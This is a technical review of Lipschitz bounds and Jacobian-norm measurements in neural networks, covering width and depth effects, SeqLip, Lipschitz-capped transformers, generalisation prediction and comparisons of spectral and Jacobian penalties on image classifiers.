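Widening the hidden layer of the MNIST1D network from 256 to 65,536 units changed the pattern. The largest Jacobian norm grew 40-fold during training and the product bound only 10-fold, so the measured ratio of bound to norm fell to a quarter of its initial value. The bound is never below the norm, so this ratio was at least 1 after training and must have been at least 4 before it. At this width, that contradicts Khromov and Singh's statement that the two quantities start from similar values and then drift apart.

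Before training, the gap between the product bound and the Jacobian norm was probably about 4 at width 256 and about 40 at width 65,536. These estimates use the formula for the norm of a random matrix and assume that the weights came from the default random distribution in PyTorch, the software the experiments used. The same calculation gives a starting Jacobian norm of 0.35, close to the 0.37 that Khromov and Singh measured at width 256. A wider hidden layer raises the norm of the first weight matrix but hardly changes the Jacobian, so the bound starts out looser in wider networks. On these estimates, the gap after training was about 4 for the narrow network and 10 for the wide one.

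In a series of convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, the product bound and the largest Jacobian norm both increased with width, which sets the number of channels, until the network had about as many parameters as training images, and then decreased. The test loss followed the same curve, a pattern known as double descent. In a similar series on CIFAR-10, the largest Jacobian norm for one random seed was 148 at width 5, 756 at width 10, 172 at width 20 and 106 at width 40.

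The product bound can rank networks sensibly when they share a depth and a training procedure, even if its value is far too high. In the fully connected networks on MNIST1D, both the bound and the test loss began to rise again at very large widths.

### Depth

Khromov and Singh trained MNIST1D networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 units. From two hidden layers upwards, the product bound after training grew roughly as depth to the power 3.33, and the largest measured Jacobian norm roughly as depth to the power 2.03. The ratio of the bound to the norm therefore grew about 3.3-fold from two hidden layers to five, or about 1.5-fold per added layer.

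Before training, the exponents were 0.30 for the bound and −2.52 for the norm, so the same step widened the gap about 13-fold, or 2.4-fold per layer. These factors are rough because the power laws were fitted to four depths, but the difference between the trained and untrained factors is large. Training evidently aligned the layers better, so each added layer loosened the bound less than in a random network.

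As measured by the Jacobian norm, deeper networks were also less sensitive than shallower ones before training but more sensitive afterwards. The product bound does not reflect this reversal because it rises with depth in both cases.

### ResNet-50 and wider searches

In ResNet-50, the measured gap reached about 40 orders of magnitude. The bound was already around $10^{27}$ before training. A gap of $10^{40}$ spread over 50 weight layers is a factor of about 6.3 per layer, much more than in the small networks.

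Batch normalisation probably contributes to the looseness. After training, a batch normalisation layer multiplies each channel by a fixed number, and Khromov and Singh use the largest of these numbers as the layer's factor in the product. A channel with a weak signal can have a large multiplier. The bound then multiplies it by the norm of the preceding convolution, even though that norm may come from a different channel. This mismatch recurs dozens of times in ResNet-50, and the network's residual connections loosen the bound further.

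The Jacobian norms for ResNet-50 come from 200,000 of the roughly 1.2 million training images, because computing all of them for one stage of training would take almost as much computation as the training itself. To measure how far a sample underestimates the largest norm, Khromov and Singh computed every norm for the smaller ResNet-18 and then drew random subsets. The largest norm in a subset of 50,000 images was on average 21% below the largest in the full set. With 200,000 images the shortfall was 11%, and with 400,000 it was 6%.

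They also searched beyond the training images:

- For ResNet-18, they took the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms and averaged them in pairs. The norms at these blends were higher than at ordinary images, but the shift was less than twofold.
- For MNIST1D, they evaluated about a million blends of training or test examples. The largest norm lay much closer to the value from the training set than to the product bound.
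- For six convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, they moved each training image by an adversarial attack. The largest norm rose in three networks, by at most 4.5%, and fell in the other three.

The attack is weak evidence because such attacks look for inputs with a high loss rather than a large Jacobian norm. All three searches support the claim that the training set gives a fair estimate of the largest Jacobian norm near the data, which Khromov and Singh call the effective Lipschitz constant. Because the searches stay close to the data, they provide little evidence about the rest of input space.

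Missing a steeper input would matter little for ResNet-50. Even if the search had missed an input where the network is a million times steeper, 34 of the 40 orders of magnitude would still be looseness. For the MNIST1D network, where the estimated gap is a factor of 4, an undiscovered input where the network is only twice as steep would cut the looseness to a factor of 2.

### Which number follows the network's behaviour

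Khromov and Singh also trained the MNIST1D network of width 256 with a multiple of the largest Jacobian norm added to the loss as a penalty. They recomputed the norm on the whole training set after every epoch. The test loss improved while the product bound hardly changed, so in this experiment the bound did not reflect the change in the network that improved its performance on new data.

The output layer can also loosen the product bound. Classifiers usually end in a softmax, which turns the outputs into probabilities. Including it in the function greatly reduced the largest Jacobian norm, but it can only halve the product bound, because its exact Lipschitz constant is 1/2, according to Luo and colleagues. When one class is far ahead, a softmax hardly responds to changes in its inputs, but the bound is based on its steepest response.

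The Jacobian norm is also a limited indicator. In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, misclassified images had high norms more often than correctly classified ones, but the correlation between an image's norm and its loss was only 0.03. The norm at a single image is therefore almost useless for predicting the loss there, though the largest norm may help to compare networks.

A small norm does not always mean that a network has learned well, since a network that ignores its input has a Lipschitz constant of zero. As Khromov and Singh shuffled more of the CIFAR-10 labels, the largest norm first rose, because the networks' outputs had to change more sharply to fit the wrong labels. Past a certain level of noise, the networks could no longer fit them, and the norm fell again.

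### Refining the bound one pair of layers at a time

Five years before these measurements, Scaman and Virmaux had tried to remove some of the looseness without running a search over inputs. Their refined bound, SeqLip, starts from the singular value decomposition $W_k = U_k \Sigma_k V_k^{\top}$ of each of the $K$ weight matrices. It divides the singular values of every inner layer evenly between the layer's two neighbours by taking square roots, which leaves one factor for each activation layer:

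$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\le\; \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \; \max_{z_k \in [0,1]^{n_k}} \big\| \tilde\Sigma_{k+1} V_{k+1}^{\top}\, \mathrm{diag}(z_k)\, U_k \tilde\Sigma_k \big\|_2 .$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of units in layer $k$, and $z_k$ contains the slopes of their activations. $\tilde\Sigma_k$ is $\Sigma_k$ for the first and last layers and its square root for the others. The middle of each factor, $V_{k+1}^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}(z_k)\,U_k$, measures how well the output directions of layer $k$ line up with the input directions that layer $k+1$ stretches. SeqLip still uses the worst pattern of active units for each pair of adjacent layers separately.

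For layers of up to 20 units, a computer can try every pattern, at most about a million. For larger layers, Scaman and Virmaux used gradient ascent, whose error was at most 1% wherever they could check it. For the largest layers, they kept only the first 200 singular vectors. Both shortcuts can only lower the result, so the version that uses them does not guarantee an upper bound.

They applied the method to networks as large as AlexNet, an image classifier with eight weight layers. They estimate that random singular vectors would tighten the bound by a factor of $\pi$ per activation layer, or about 3,000-fold for a network of this depth. They describe this as the best improvement one can hope for, since the singular vectors of trained layers are not independent. At the same rate, the 49 steps between ResNet-50's weight layers would give a factor of about $10^{24}$, well short of $10^{40}$,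 and SeqLip does not cover residual connections.

### Transformers with capped weights

Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz bound over all inputs, so Khromov and Singh could report only Jacobian norms for a vision transformer. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) changed the architecture to give it a finite bound, then capped the weights throughout training.

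They divided the attention scores by the dimension $d$ instead of its square root. They removed layer normalisation and scaled the GELU activation down so that its steepest slope is 1. They also replaced the usual residual connection, $x + \mathrm{block}(x)$, by a weighted average. In a transformer with $N$ layers, each with an attention block and a small feed-forward network (an MLP), one residual connection updates the overall bound $L$ by

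$$L \;\leftarrow\; \Big(1 - \tfrac{1}{2N}\Big) L + \tfrac{1}{2N}\, L \, L_{\text{block}} .$$

If every block has Lipschitz constant 1, the bound stays at 1 at any depth. With ordinary residual connections, the bound would double at every block.

The caps apply to a rescaled spectral norm, which equals 1 when a matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs has spectral norm $\sqrt{d_{\text{out}}/d_{\text{in}}}$. The bounds for the whole transformer likewise use the root-mean-square size of each token's vector, so they are not directly comparable with those for ResNet-50.

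Newhouse and colleagues compared seven ways to control the norms. Several depend on Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a spectral norm no larger than the learning rate $\eta$. With Muon, even plain weight decay of strength $\lambda$ imposes a hard cap, because one step takes a norm $w$ to at most $w(1 - \lambda\eta) + \eta$, which is smaller than $w$ whenever $w$ exceeds $1/\lambda$. AdamW, the more common optimiser, does not limit the spectral norm of its updates, so this argument does not apply to it.

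Their own method, the spectral soft cap, acts mainly on the large singular values. It replaces every singular value $\sigma$ by $p_2(p_1(\sigma))$, where

$$p_1(\sigma) = \sigma - \alpha\sigma^3, \qquad p_2(\sigma) = \sigma + \alpha\sigma^3 .$$

No decomposition is needed, because $W W^{\top} W$ has the same singular vectors as $W$, and its singular values are the cubes of those of $W$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a singular value of 1 falls to 0.973, while a singular value of 0.2 changes by less than 0.01%. Newhouse and colleagues choose the smallest $\alpha$ that offsets the largest possible growth in one Muon step, so the norm never exceeds the cap.

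On small problems, networks with low bounds still performed well. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached a validation loss of 1.29 on Shakespeare's text, against 1.47 for a published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. They then trained models with 145 million parameters on text from the internet and compared them with a heavily optimised version of NanoGPT, an open reproduction of the language model GPT-2. Accuracy below is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly.

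| Model | Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT baseline | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer, an earlier design | none | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | $10^{134}$ | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 |

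The model with a bound of 10 lost almost half of the baseline's accuracy. Matching the baseline took a bound of $10^{264}$ and four times as much training text. The caps were still useful when the bound was too large to be, because the modified architecture diverged during training without them.

The size of the bound is a poor guide to accuracy in these models. LipsFormer and the normalised model with a cap of 8 have bounds within four orders of magnitude of each other, yet their accuracies differ by six percentage points. The soft-capped model has a bound 24 orders of magnitude lower than the normalised one and is slightly more accurate.

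Most of the $10^{264}$ must come from attention. With a cap of 16, the two matrices of an MLP block give it a Lipschitz constant of at most 256. By the update rule, all $N$ such blocks together multiply the bound by at most

$$\Big(1 + \tfrac{255}{2N}\Big)^{N} < e^{127.5} \approx 10^{55}$$

at any depth. The bound for an attention block is worse because it also depends on the size of the activations that enter the block. Newhouse and colleagues therefore first compute a worst case for these activations, layer by layer, and the worst case grows with depth when the cap is above 1. With a cap of 1 the activations cannot grow, and the bound stays at 10.

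Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation entry in the model with the bound of $10^{264}$ was 160, and Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from the worst case. But a function with small values can still change steeply, so small activations do not imply low sensitivity. Newhouse and colleagues report no Jacobian norms for these models, so how loose the $10^{264}$ bound is remains unmeasured.

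It is also unclear whether the low accuracy at a bound of 10 is due to a limit of such functions or to the training method. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) addresses the first possibility by studying which functions transformers with a controlled Lipschitz constant can approximate.

### Predicting generalisation

Looseness by a constant factor doesn't affect a ranking of networks, just as it doesn't harm a penalty. *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport* (Chuang, Mroueh and colleagues, 2021) provides a test of whether the bound ranks networks well when they differ in depth and width. The paper uses data from a 2020 competition on predicting generalisation, which consist of eight collections of trained networks. Those in each collection share a dataset and a general architecture but differ in hyperparameters. The task is to compute a number from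 each network and its training data that ranks the networks by generalisation error, the difference between test and training error.

Chuang and colleagues start from the margin, which is the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class. Like the Jacobian norm, the margin grows with the scale of the outputs, so they divide it by both the spread of each class's examples in one of the network's layers and an estimate of the margin's Lipschitz constant. The network's score is the median of the result over the training examples.

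They tried two estimates of the Lipschitz constant. The first is the product of the layer norms. The second takes the difference between the Jacobian's row for the correct class and its row for the strongest competing class, and uses the largest norm of this difference over the training examples of a class. The difference determines how fast the margin changes, and its norm is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the spectral norm of the Jacobian.

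The table gives the competition's measure of how much information each version carries about the generalisation error; higher is better. VGG, NiN and FCN are types of convolutional network. Chuang and colleagues measured the spread in the first and eighth layers, using the deepest convolutional layer instead of the eighth in shallower networks.

| Data and network | Product bound, 1st layer | Jacobian norm, 1st layer | Product bound, 8th layer | Jacobian norm, 8th layer |
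|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, VGG | 3.20 | 5.34 | 1.08 | 30.42 |
| SVHN, NiN | 1.19 | 26.78 | 2.26 | 26.75 |
| CINIC, FCN with batch normalisation | 0.31 | 37.00 | 0.69 | 6.05 |
| CINIC, FCN | 2.68 | 16.93 | 0.91 | 15.19 |
| Flowers, NiN | 0.24 | 6.26 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| Pets, NiN | 2.43 | 2.11 | 0.99 | 1.60 |
| Fashion, VGG | 0.58 | 1.82 | 1.99 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR, NiN | 7.06 | 15.75 | 4.72 | 2.26 |

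The Jacobian norm did better in 13 of the 16 comparisons. The product bound did better on Pets with the first layer, and on Fashion and the NiN networks on CIFAR with the eighth. Chuang and colleagues repeated the Jacobian version on four random subsets of the training data, and all three deficits are well above the standard deviation between subsets, so they are probably not due to sampling. But all the scores in these three comparisons are below 5, so neither version predicted much. The product bound never scored above 7.06, while the Jacobian norm scored above 15 in seven comparisons.

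Unequal looseness would explain this result. The networks within a collection differ in depth, and the product bound gets looser with depth. Dividing the margins by the bound then shrinks the scores of deep networks regardless of how well they generalise. In one group of four VGG networks, an older score that also divides margins by layer norms even ranked networks with larger errors as better.

The better predictor has a weaker claim to being a guarantee. Chuang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the test error is at most the share of training examples with a margin below $\gamma$, plus a term proportional to $\mathrm{Lip}/\gamma$, plus a small sampling term. Replacing $\mathrm{Lip}$ by an upper bound keeps this statement true, though perhaps uselessly weak. The largest norm over the data is a lower limit, so replacing $\mathrm{Lip}$ by it leaves out a positive term proportional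 to

$$\frac{\mathrm{Lip} - \widehat{\mathrm{Lip}}}{\gamma},$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{Lip}}$ is the estimate from the data. This is the search shortfall again, and they leave the problem of bounding it to future work.

A more recent theory uses neither estimate. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, object that generalisation bounds built on products of norms blow up exponentially. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, they bound the difference between test and training loss by

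$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{L} (d_l + d_{l-1})\, r_{l-1}} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $d_l$ is the width of layer $l$, and $r_{l-1}$ is roughly the number of directions that the data occupy in layer $l-1$. The layers contribute to a sum instead of a product, so one more layer does not multiply the result. Li and Xu report guarantees that are orders of magnitude tighter, and in their experiments the bound fell as networks grew. The version that uses only the training data rests on an extra condition, however, and they leave open when trained networks satisfy it.

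## Penalising the exact norm or the bound: a direct comparison on image classifiers

When Yoshida and Miyato introduced the layer penalty, they compared it with weight decay but not with the Jacobian penalty, which they judged impractical because differentiating a Jacobian with respect to the weights takes too much computation. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on small colour photographs, once with batches of 64 images and once with batches of 4,096. Large batches let many processors compute an update in parallel, but the resulting networks tend to do worse on new data. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

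| Network and data | Batch size | No penalty | Weight decay | Layer penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 90.4 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 85.8 | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| NIN, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 62.6 | 67.2 | 66.9 |
| NIN, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 59.7 | 61.8 | 64.0 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 67.5 | 71.8 | 70.9 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 63.9 | 67.1 | 69.7 |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 64 | 72.4 | 72.3 | 73.5 |
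| DenseNet, STL-10 | 4,096 | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.7 |

With large batches, the layer penalty beat weight decay in all four settings, by about 2 points on average. With small batches, it did better in two settings and worse in two, with an average gain of 0.2 points. Yoshida and Miyato report one number per setting without a spread, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance. They also used the same penalty weight in all eight settings, chosen because it did reasonably well everywhere, and tuning it separately for each setting could have changed the ranking.

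In a DenseNet trained with weight decay, a few singular values of each weight matrix were much larger than the rest, as they were without any penalty. The layer penalty made the singular values nearly equal, because its gradient lowers the largest one until it equals the second largest, then lowers both, and so on.

Yoshida and Miyato also argued against penalties at training points. They found that the length of the loss gradient with respect to the input grew at test images during training, along with the gap between training and test accuracy. At the DenseNet's training images it shrank while the gap grew, so it was not a useful predictor of the gap. But for cross-entropy loss this gradient is $J^{\top}(p - y)$, where $J$ is the network's Jacobian, $p$ contains the predicted probabilities, and $y$ has a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Once the network fits a training image,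 $p - y$ is almost zero, so the loss gradient can be small even when $J$ is large. Khromov and Singh found that the largest Jacobian norm at training points grows during training. The argument therefore applies to penalising the loss gradient at training points, but not to penalising the Jacobian there.

### Earlier routes to the Jacobian's own norm

The Jacobian penalty already had a theoretical case behind it. Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, studied the distance $\gamma$ from a training image to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. If $o$ measures how far the correct class leads at the output, then

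$$\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{o}{\sup_{x}\|J(x)\|_2} \;\ge\; \frac{o}{\prod_l \|W_l\|_2} \;\ge\; \frac{o}{\prod_l \|W_l\|_F} ,$$

where the supremum runs over inputs within distance $\gamma$ of the image. Each step to the right weakens the guarantee. They therefore wanted to penalise the average of $\|J(x_i)\|_2^2$, but its gradient seemed to require a singular value decomposition for every training point, so they settled for the squared Frobenius norm. In fully connected networks with two to four layers, this penalty always beat weight decay on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. A four-layer network trained on 20,000 digits with the Jacobian penalty matched one trained on 50,000 with weight decay.

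Power iteration makes the decomposition unnecessary. An appendix to *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) proposed running it on the Jacobian $J$ of the whole network, which requires computing $J^{\top}u$ and $Jv$. Backpropagation gives $J^{\top}u$ as the gradient of $u \cdot f(x)$ with respect to $x$. A second differentiation, of $v \cdot (J^{\top}u)$ with respect to $u$, gives $Jv$.

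*Model-Aware Regularization For Learning Approaches To Inverse Problems* (2020) used power iteration through a network during training. With three rounds, its estimates for a fully connected network were almost identical to those from power iteration on the stored Jacobian. Storing the Jacobian was impractical for a convolutional network, where ten examples filled 16 gigabytes of memory. Johansson and colleagues took up the idea in 2022 and added a direct comparison with the layer penalty on image classifiers.

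### Power iteration through a whole network

For a ReLU network, the algorithm of Johansson and colleagues treats each training image $x$ as follows.

1. Pass $x$ through the network as usual and record which hidden units are active. These records are the diagonals of the matrices $Z_1, \dots, Z_{L-1}$.
2. Draw a random vector $v$ of the same shape as the image and scale it to length one.
3. Send $v$ forward through the same layers with every bias set to zero. Instead of applying ReLU, multiply each hidden unit's value by its recorded one or zero. The output is $u = J(x)v$.
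4. Scale $u$ to length one and send it back through the transposed layers in reverse order, with the same ones and zeros. The result is $J(x)^{\top}u$.
5. Divide the length of $J(x)^{\top}u$ by the length of $u$. This ratio is the estimate of $\|J(x)\|_2$.

The training program averages the estimates over the batch, multiplies by $\lambda$, adds the result to the loss and differentiates the total with respect to the weights. It processes all images in a batch together, each with its own random vector $v$ and record of active units. The record stays fixed as $v$ passes through the network, because applying ReLU to $v$ itself would activate a different set of units and the output would no longer be $J(x)v$.

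In the network worked by hand earlier, the Jacobian with both units active is $\mathrm{diag}(3, 2)$. Starting from a vector with equal components in both directions, one round gives an estimate of 2.73 for a true norm of 3. Step 5 needs care when reimplementing the method, because the printed pseudocode stores $Jv$ as $v$ and then divides by its length. Read literally, the pseudocode would give the same result if the Jacobian doubled.

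The gradient shows how this penalty differs from the layer penalty. Suppose the iteration has converged to the singular vectors $u_1$ and $v_1$ of the whole Jacobian. Then

$$\frac{\partial \|J\|_2}{\partial W_l} = p_l\, q_l^{\top} ,$$

where $q_l$ is the signal that enters layer $l$ when $v_1$ travels forward, and $p_l$ is the signal that arrives at the layer's output when $u_1$ travels back. Each layer changes only along the directions that the network's most amplified signal uses. The layer penalty uses the singular vectors of $W_l$ alone, which that signal may never touch. The biases get no gradient from the Jacobian penalty, because within a linear region the Jacobian does not depend on them.

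Other kinds of layer need small changes. A max-pooling layer keeps the largest value in each window of its input. The algorithm records the position of that value when $x$ passes through. On the forward pass for $v$, it takes the entry at that position, even if a neighbouring entry is larger. On the backward pass, it returns the value to that position and fills the rest of the window with zeros.

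Skip connections need no special treatment because adding a block's input to its output is a linear operation. The algorithm measures the norm of $I + A$ directly, including any cancellation between the two terms, so it avoids the layer penalty's error in the earlier example with $A = -0.5\,I$.

Batch normalisation is harder to handle because during training it divides by a variance computed from the whole batch, so the layer is not piecewise linear and each image's output depends on all the other images in the batch. Johansson and colleagues hold the batch's mean and variance fixed while they estimate the norm. This ignores the influence of one image on another's output, which they consider irrelevant in practice. After training, the network uses running averages instead of batch statistics, so the penalised norm is close but not identical to that of the deployed network.

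For smooth activations, the method records slopes instead of ones and zeros. Johansson and colleagues suggest computing $Jv$ by reversing the edges of the computational graph, but warn that this may require modifying the framework's C++ internals. The double differentiation described in 2018 does not require such changes.

### Accuracy over five runs

Johansson and colleagues compared the penalties on three ten-class datasets: CIFAR-10, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). For the two greyscale datasets they trained a LeNet variant with two convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and only about 62,000 parameters. For CIFAR-10 they used VGG16 with batch normalisation after every convolution. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the accuracy, in per cent, over five runs.

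| Penalty | CIFAR-10 | KMNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian, spectral norm (near-exact) | 90.20 ± 0.61 | 96.61 ± 0.14 | 91.10 ± 0.06 |
| Jacobian, Frobenius norm | 90.21 ± 0.69 | 96.39 ± 0.08 | 91.00 ± 0.16 |
| Layer penalty | 89.37 ± 0.70 | 95.72 ± 0.21 | 90.66 ± 0.26 |
| Weight decay | 89.94 ± 0.76 | 95.58 ± 0.05 | 90.64 ± 0.30 |
| None | 88.59 ± 0.67 | 94.36 ± 0.26 | 90.35 ± 0.28 |

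The near-exact penalty beat the layer penalty on all three datasets, though the evidence is weakest on CIFAR-10. On KMNIST the difference is 0.89 points (95% confidence interval about 0.6 to 1.2), which removes a fifth of the layer penalty's errors. On FashionMNIST it is 0.44 points (about 0.1 to 0.8). On CIFAR-10 it is 0.83 points, but that is about as large as the spread between runs, and the interval (−0.1 to 1.8) includes zero. Johansson and colleagues claim a significant advantage only for KMNIST and FashionMNIST.

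The layer penalty and weight decay performed about equally well. The layer penalty was 0.14 points better on KMNIST, 0.02 better on FashionMNIST and 0.57 worse on CIFAR-10, all within the noise. These networks trained on batches of 16, 32 or 128 images, and the results agree with the small-batch rows of the 2017 table. The comparison did not include large batches, where the layer penalty had done best.

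### Other explanations for the gap

Model selection, as well as the looseness of the bound, could contribute to the difference between the two penalties. Johansson and colleagues chose the settings for each method by the lowest mean loss on a validation set and then measured accuracy on the same set, although the table's caption calls it test accuracy. Choosing the best of several results on the data used for scoring slightly inflates the measured accuracy. Each of the four penalties had the same number of settings to choose from, 16 for LeNet and five for VGG16, so the inflation should be similar for all of them. The networks without a penalty had no $\lambda$ to tune, so their accuracy was probably inflated less, which exaggerates the gain of every penalty over none.

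The search for $\lambda$ was also coarse, with values ten times apart. All the penalties used the same grid, although a given $\lambda$ means something different in each. A method whose best value fell between two grid points would have lost some accuracy because of the grid. The paper does not list the selected values.

Another difference is that the layer penalty squares its norms and the near-exact penalty does not. The gradient of $\|J\|_2^2$ is the gradient of $\|J\|_2$ multiplied by $2\|J\|_2$, so squaring a Jacobian penalty gives more weight to the training images where the network is steepest, instead of weighting all images equally. Squaring is unlikely to explain the gap in results, because the Frobenius penalty in the table is also squared and it beat the layer penalty by 0.84, 0.67 and 0.34 points.

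Batch normalisation makes the layer penalty less effective on CIFAR-10. Halving a convolution's weights halves its outputs, but the normalisation that follows divides by a standard deviation that has also halved, so the function stays the same apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the divisor. If the penalty covers only the weight matrices, as its formula implies, training can lower it by rescaling convolutions without making the network any less sensitive. Weight decay has the same weakness. Sokolić and colleagues had already recommended the Jacobian penalty for networks with normalised layers because limits on the weights do not work as intended there. LeNet has no batch normalisation, so its results give a cleaner comparison than those on CIFAR-10.

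The choice of inputs is the hardest alternative explanation to exclude. Both Jacobian penalties act at the training images, while the layer penalty acts on the function everywhere. A classifier may benefit only from being flat near the data, in which case even a perfectly tight penalty on the global Lipschitz constant would perform worse than a Jacobian penalty. Separating this effect from the looseness of the bound would require a comparison with a tight penalty that does not depend on the data. That would be difficult for LeNet because computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard.

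The table therefore supports penalising the Jacobian at the data over penalising the layers, at least for small networks and small batches. It does not show how much of the gain comes from tightness. The product bound is looser in deeper networks, so tightness may matter more there, but VGG16 is the only deep network in the comparison and its result is the least certain.

### Why the Frobenius penalty does as well

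The Frobenius penalty matched the near-exact one on CIFAR-10 and came within 0.10 points on FashionMNIST. Only the KMNIST difference, 0.22 points, is large compared with the spread. The published version of the paper, *Improved Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (2023), drops "exact" from the title, and its abstract reports comparable performance for the two norms.

Sokolić and colleagues justified their substitute with an inequality that explains much of this. With ten classes, the Frobenius norm is at most $\sqrt{10}$ times the spectral norm. Unlike the looseness of the product bound, this factor does not grow with depth, and it can vary only a little with the weights. In the hand-worked network, with both units active, the gradients of the squared Frobenius norm and the spectral norm are 25 degrees apart, compared with 75 degrees for the layer penalty.

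There is a second reason, which has to do with stopping after one round. Let $g_i$ be the component of the random vector $v$ along the $i$-th right singular vector. The squared estimate after one round is

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^4\, g_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2\, g_i^2} ,$$

a weighted average of the squared singular values. If one singular value is 1 and the other nine are 0.5, the estimate is typically only about 0.6, and its gradient acts on all ten. The near-exact penalty then behaves partly like a Frobenius penalty. If one singular value dominates, the estimate is accurate, but in that case the two norms are nearly equal anyway.

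Computing the full Frobenius norm takes one backward pass per class. A random projection reduces this to a single pass:

$$\|J\|_F^2 = m\,\mathbb{E}_v \|J^{\top}v\|^2 ,$$

where $m$ is the number of outputs and $v$ is a random vector of length one in the output space. The formula holds because the average squared length of $J^{\top}v$ over all directions is the sum of the squared singular values divided by $m$. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori used this idea in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) and found no loss of accuracy on 2,000 MNIST digits compared with the full computation. They also got somewhat better results by penalising the raw outputs instead of the probabilities after the softmax.

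Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, worked out the error of the estimate. With a single projection, its variance divided by its squared mean is at most

$$2\,\frac{m-1}{m+2} ,$$

or 1.5 for ten classes. The standard deviation for one image can thus reach 122% of the true value, but averaging over a batch of 100 images brings it down to about 12%. The worst case is a Jacobian with a single non-zero singular value. When all ten are equal, every projection gives the same answer and the error is zero. On MNIST, one projection, three projections and the full computation led to nearly identical accuracy and Jacobian norms. Training took about 1.3 times as long as without the penalty, and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

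*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) also includes a version that multiplies the Jacobian by random Gaussian vectors on the input side, which takes a forward pass. Its variance is slightly higher, but it lets the user exclude chosen input directions from the penalty.

The results of Hoffman and colleagues also show that a lower norm does not by itself improve accuracy. Their CIFAR-10 network had four convolutional and three fully connected layers.

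| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST Frobenius norm | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian penalty cut the norm 29-fold and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, while dropout gave the best accuracy but the largest norm. Hoffman and colleagues had carried over $\lambda = 0.01$ from MNIST without tuning it, so the penalty may have been too strong. Johansson and colleagues found a gain on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of penalty after searching over five values.

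The two norms may not match as closely on problems with many more classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the Frobenius norm can be up to 31.6 times the spectral norm, so the two penalties could differ much more.

### Noise, attacks and decision boundaries

Johansson and colleagues also measured how much accuracy the KMNIST and FashionMNIST networks lost on altered images. With random noise, the differences between the penalties were small. They also used three attacks that could change each pixel by up to 32/255 of its range. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss. A variant called TPGD moves the pixels to change the predicted probabilities as much as possible, and Square searches at random without gradients.

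On KMNIST, the near-exact penalty consistently gave the best protection against PGD and TPGD. Across both datasets and all attacks, no method was best overall, and every method except weight decay was best in at least one case. These curves are weak evidence about which penalty would be more robust at equal accuracy, because the networks also differed in accuracy on unaltered images and each method's $\lambda$ was chosen for low validation loss.

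Hoffman and colleagues attributed the protection to larger decision regions, the parts of input space in which the predicted class stays the same. To test this, Johansson and colleagues sampled points on spheres of different sizes around each image and searched for the smallest sphere with a point in another class. On FashionMNIST, both Jacobian penalties enlarged the regions on average. On KMNIST, all the penalties produced regions of similar size, yet weight decay protected poorly against attacks. Johansson and colleagues conclude that region size can be a misleading measure of robustness. They suggest that the shape of the loss around an image also matters, because an attack can easily increase a smooth loss with large gradients.

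Their measurement supports a weaker conclusion. An image with 784 pixels is a point in 784-dimensional space, where a random unit vector has a component of about 1/28 along any given direction. A flat boundary at distance 1 is therefore typically about 28 units away along a random line. Sampling many points reduces this distance somewhat, but the search still measures distance in random directions, while an attack looks for the nearest boundary. The similar regions on KMNIST fit well with the similar results under random noise, but they leave open whether the distance to the nearest boundary explains the protection against attacks.

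### Time and error

Johansson and colleagues timed the methods with LeNet on an NVIDIA K80, an old graphics processor. At larger batch sizes, the near-exact penalty took longer per batch than the layer penalty, as expected, since it sends a separate vector through the network for every image. They describe the extra time as small. Computing the norm analytically took about a hundred times as long as the near-exact estimate.

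That last comparison makes power iteration look better than it should. The analytical method obtained the Jacobian's ten rows in ten backward passes, one after another, and then computed the singular values of the full matrix with a standard routine. It could instead have found the largest eigenvalue of the $10 \times 10$ matrix $JJ^{\top}$ and taken its square root. This would still need the ten passes, but the decomposition would take almost no time.

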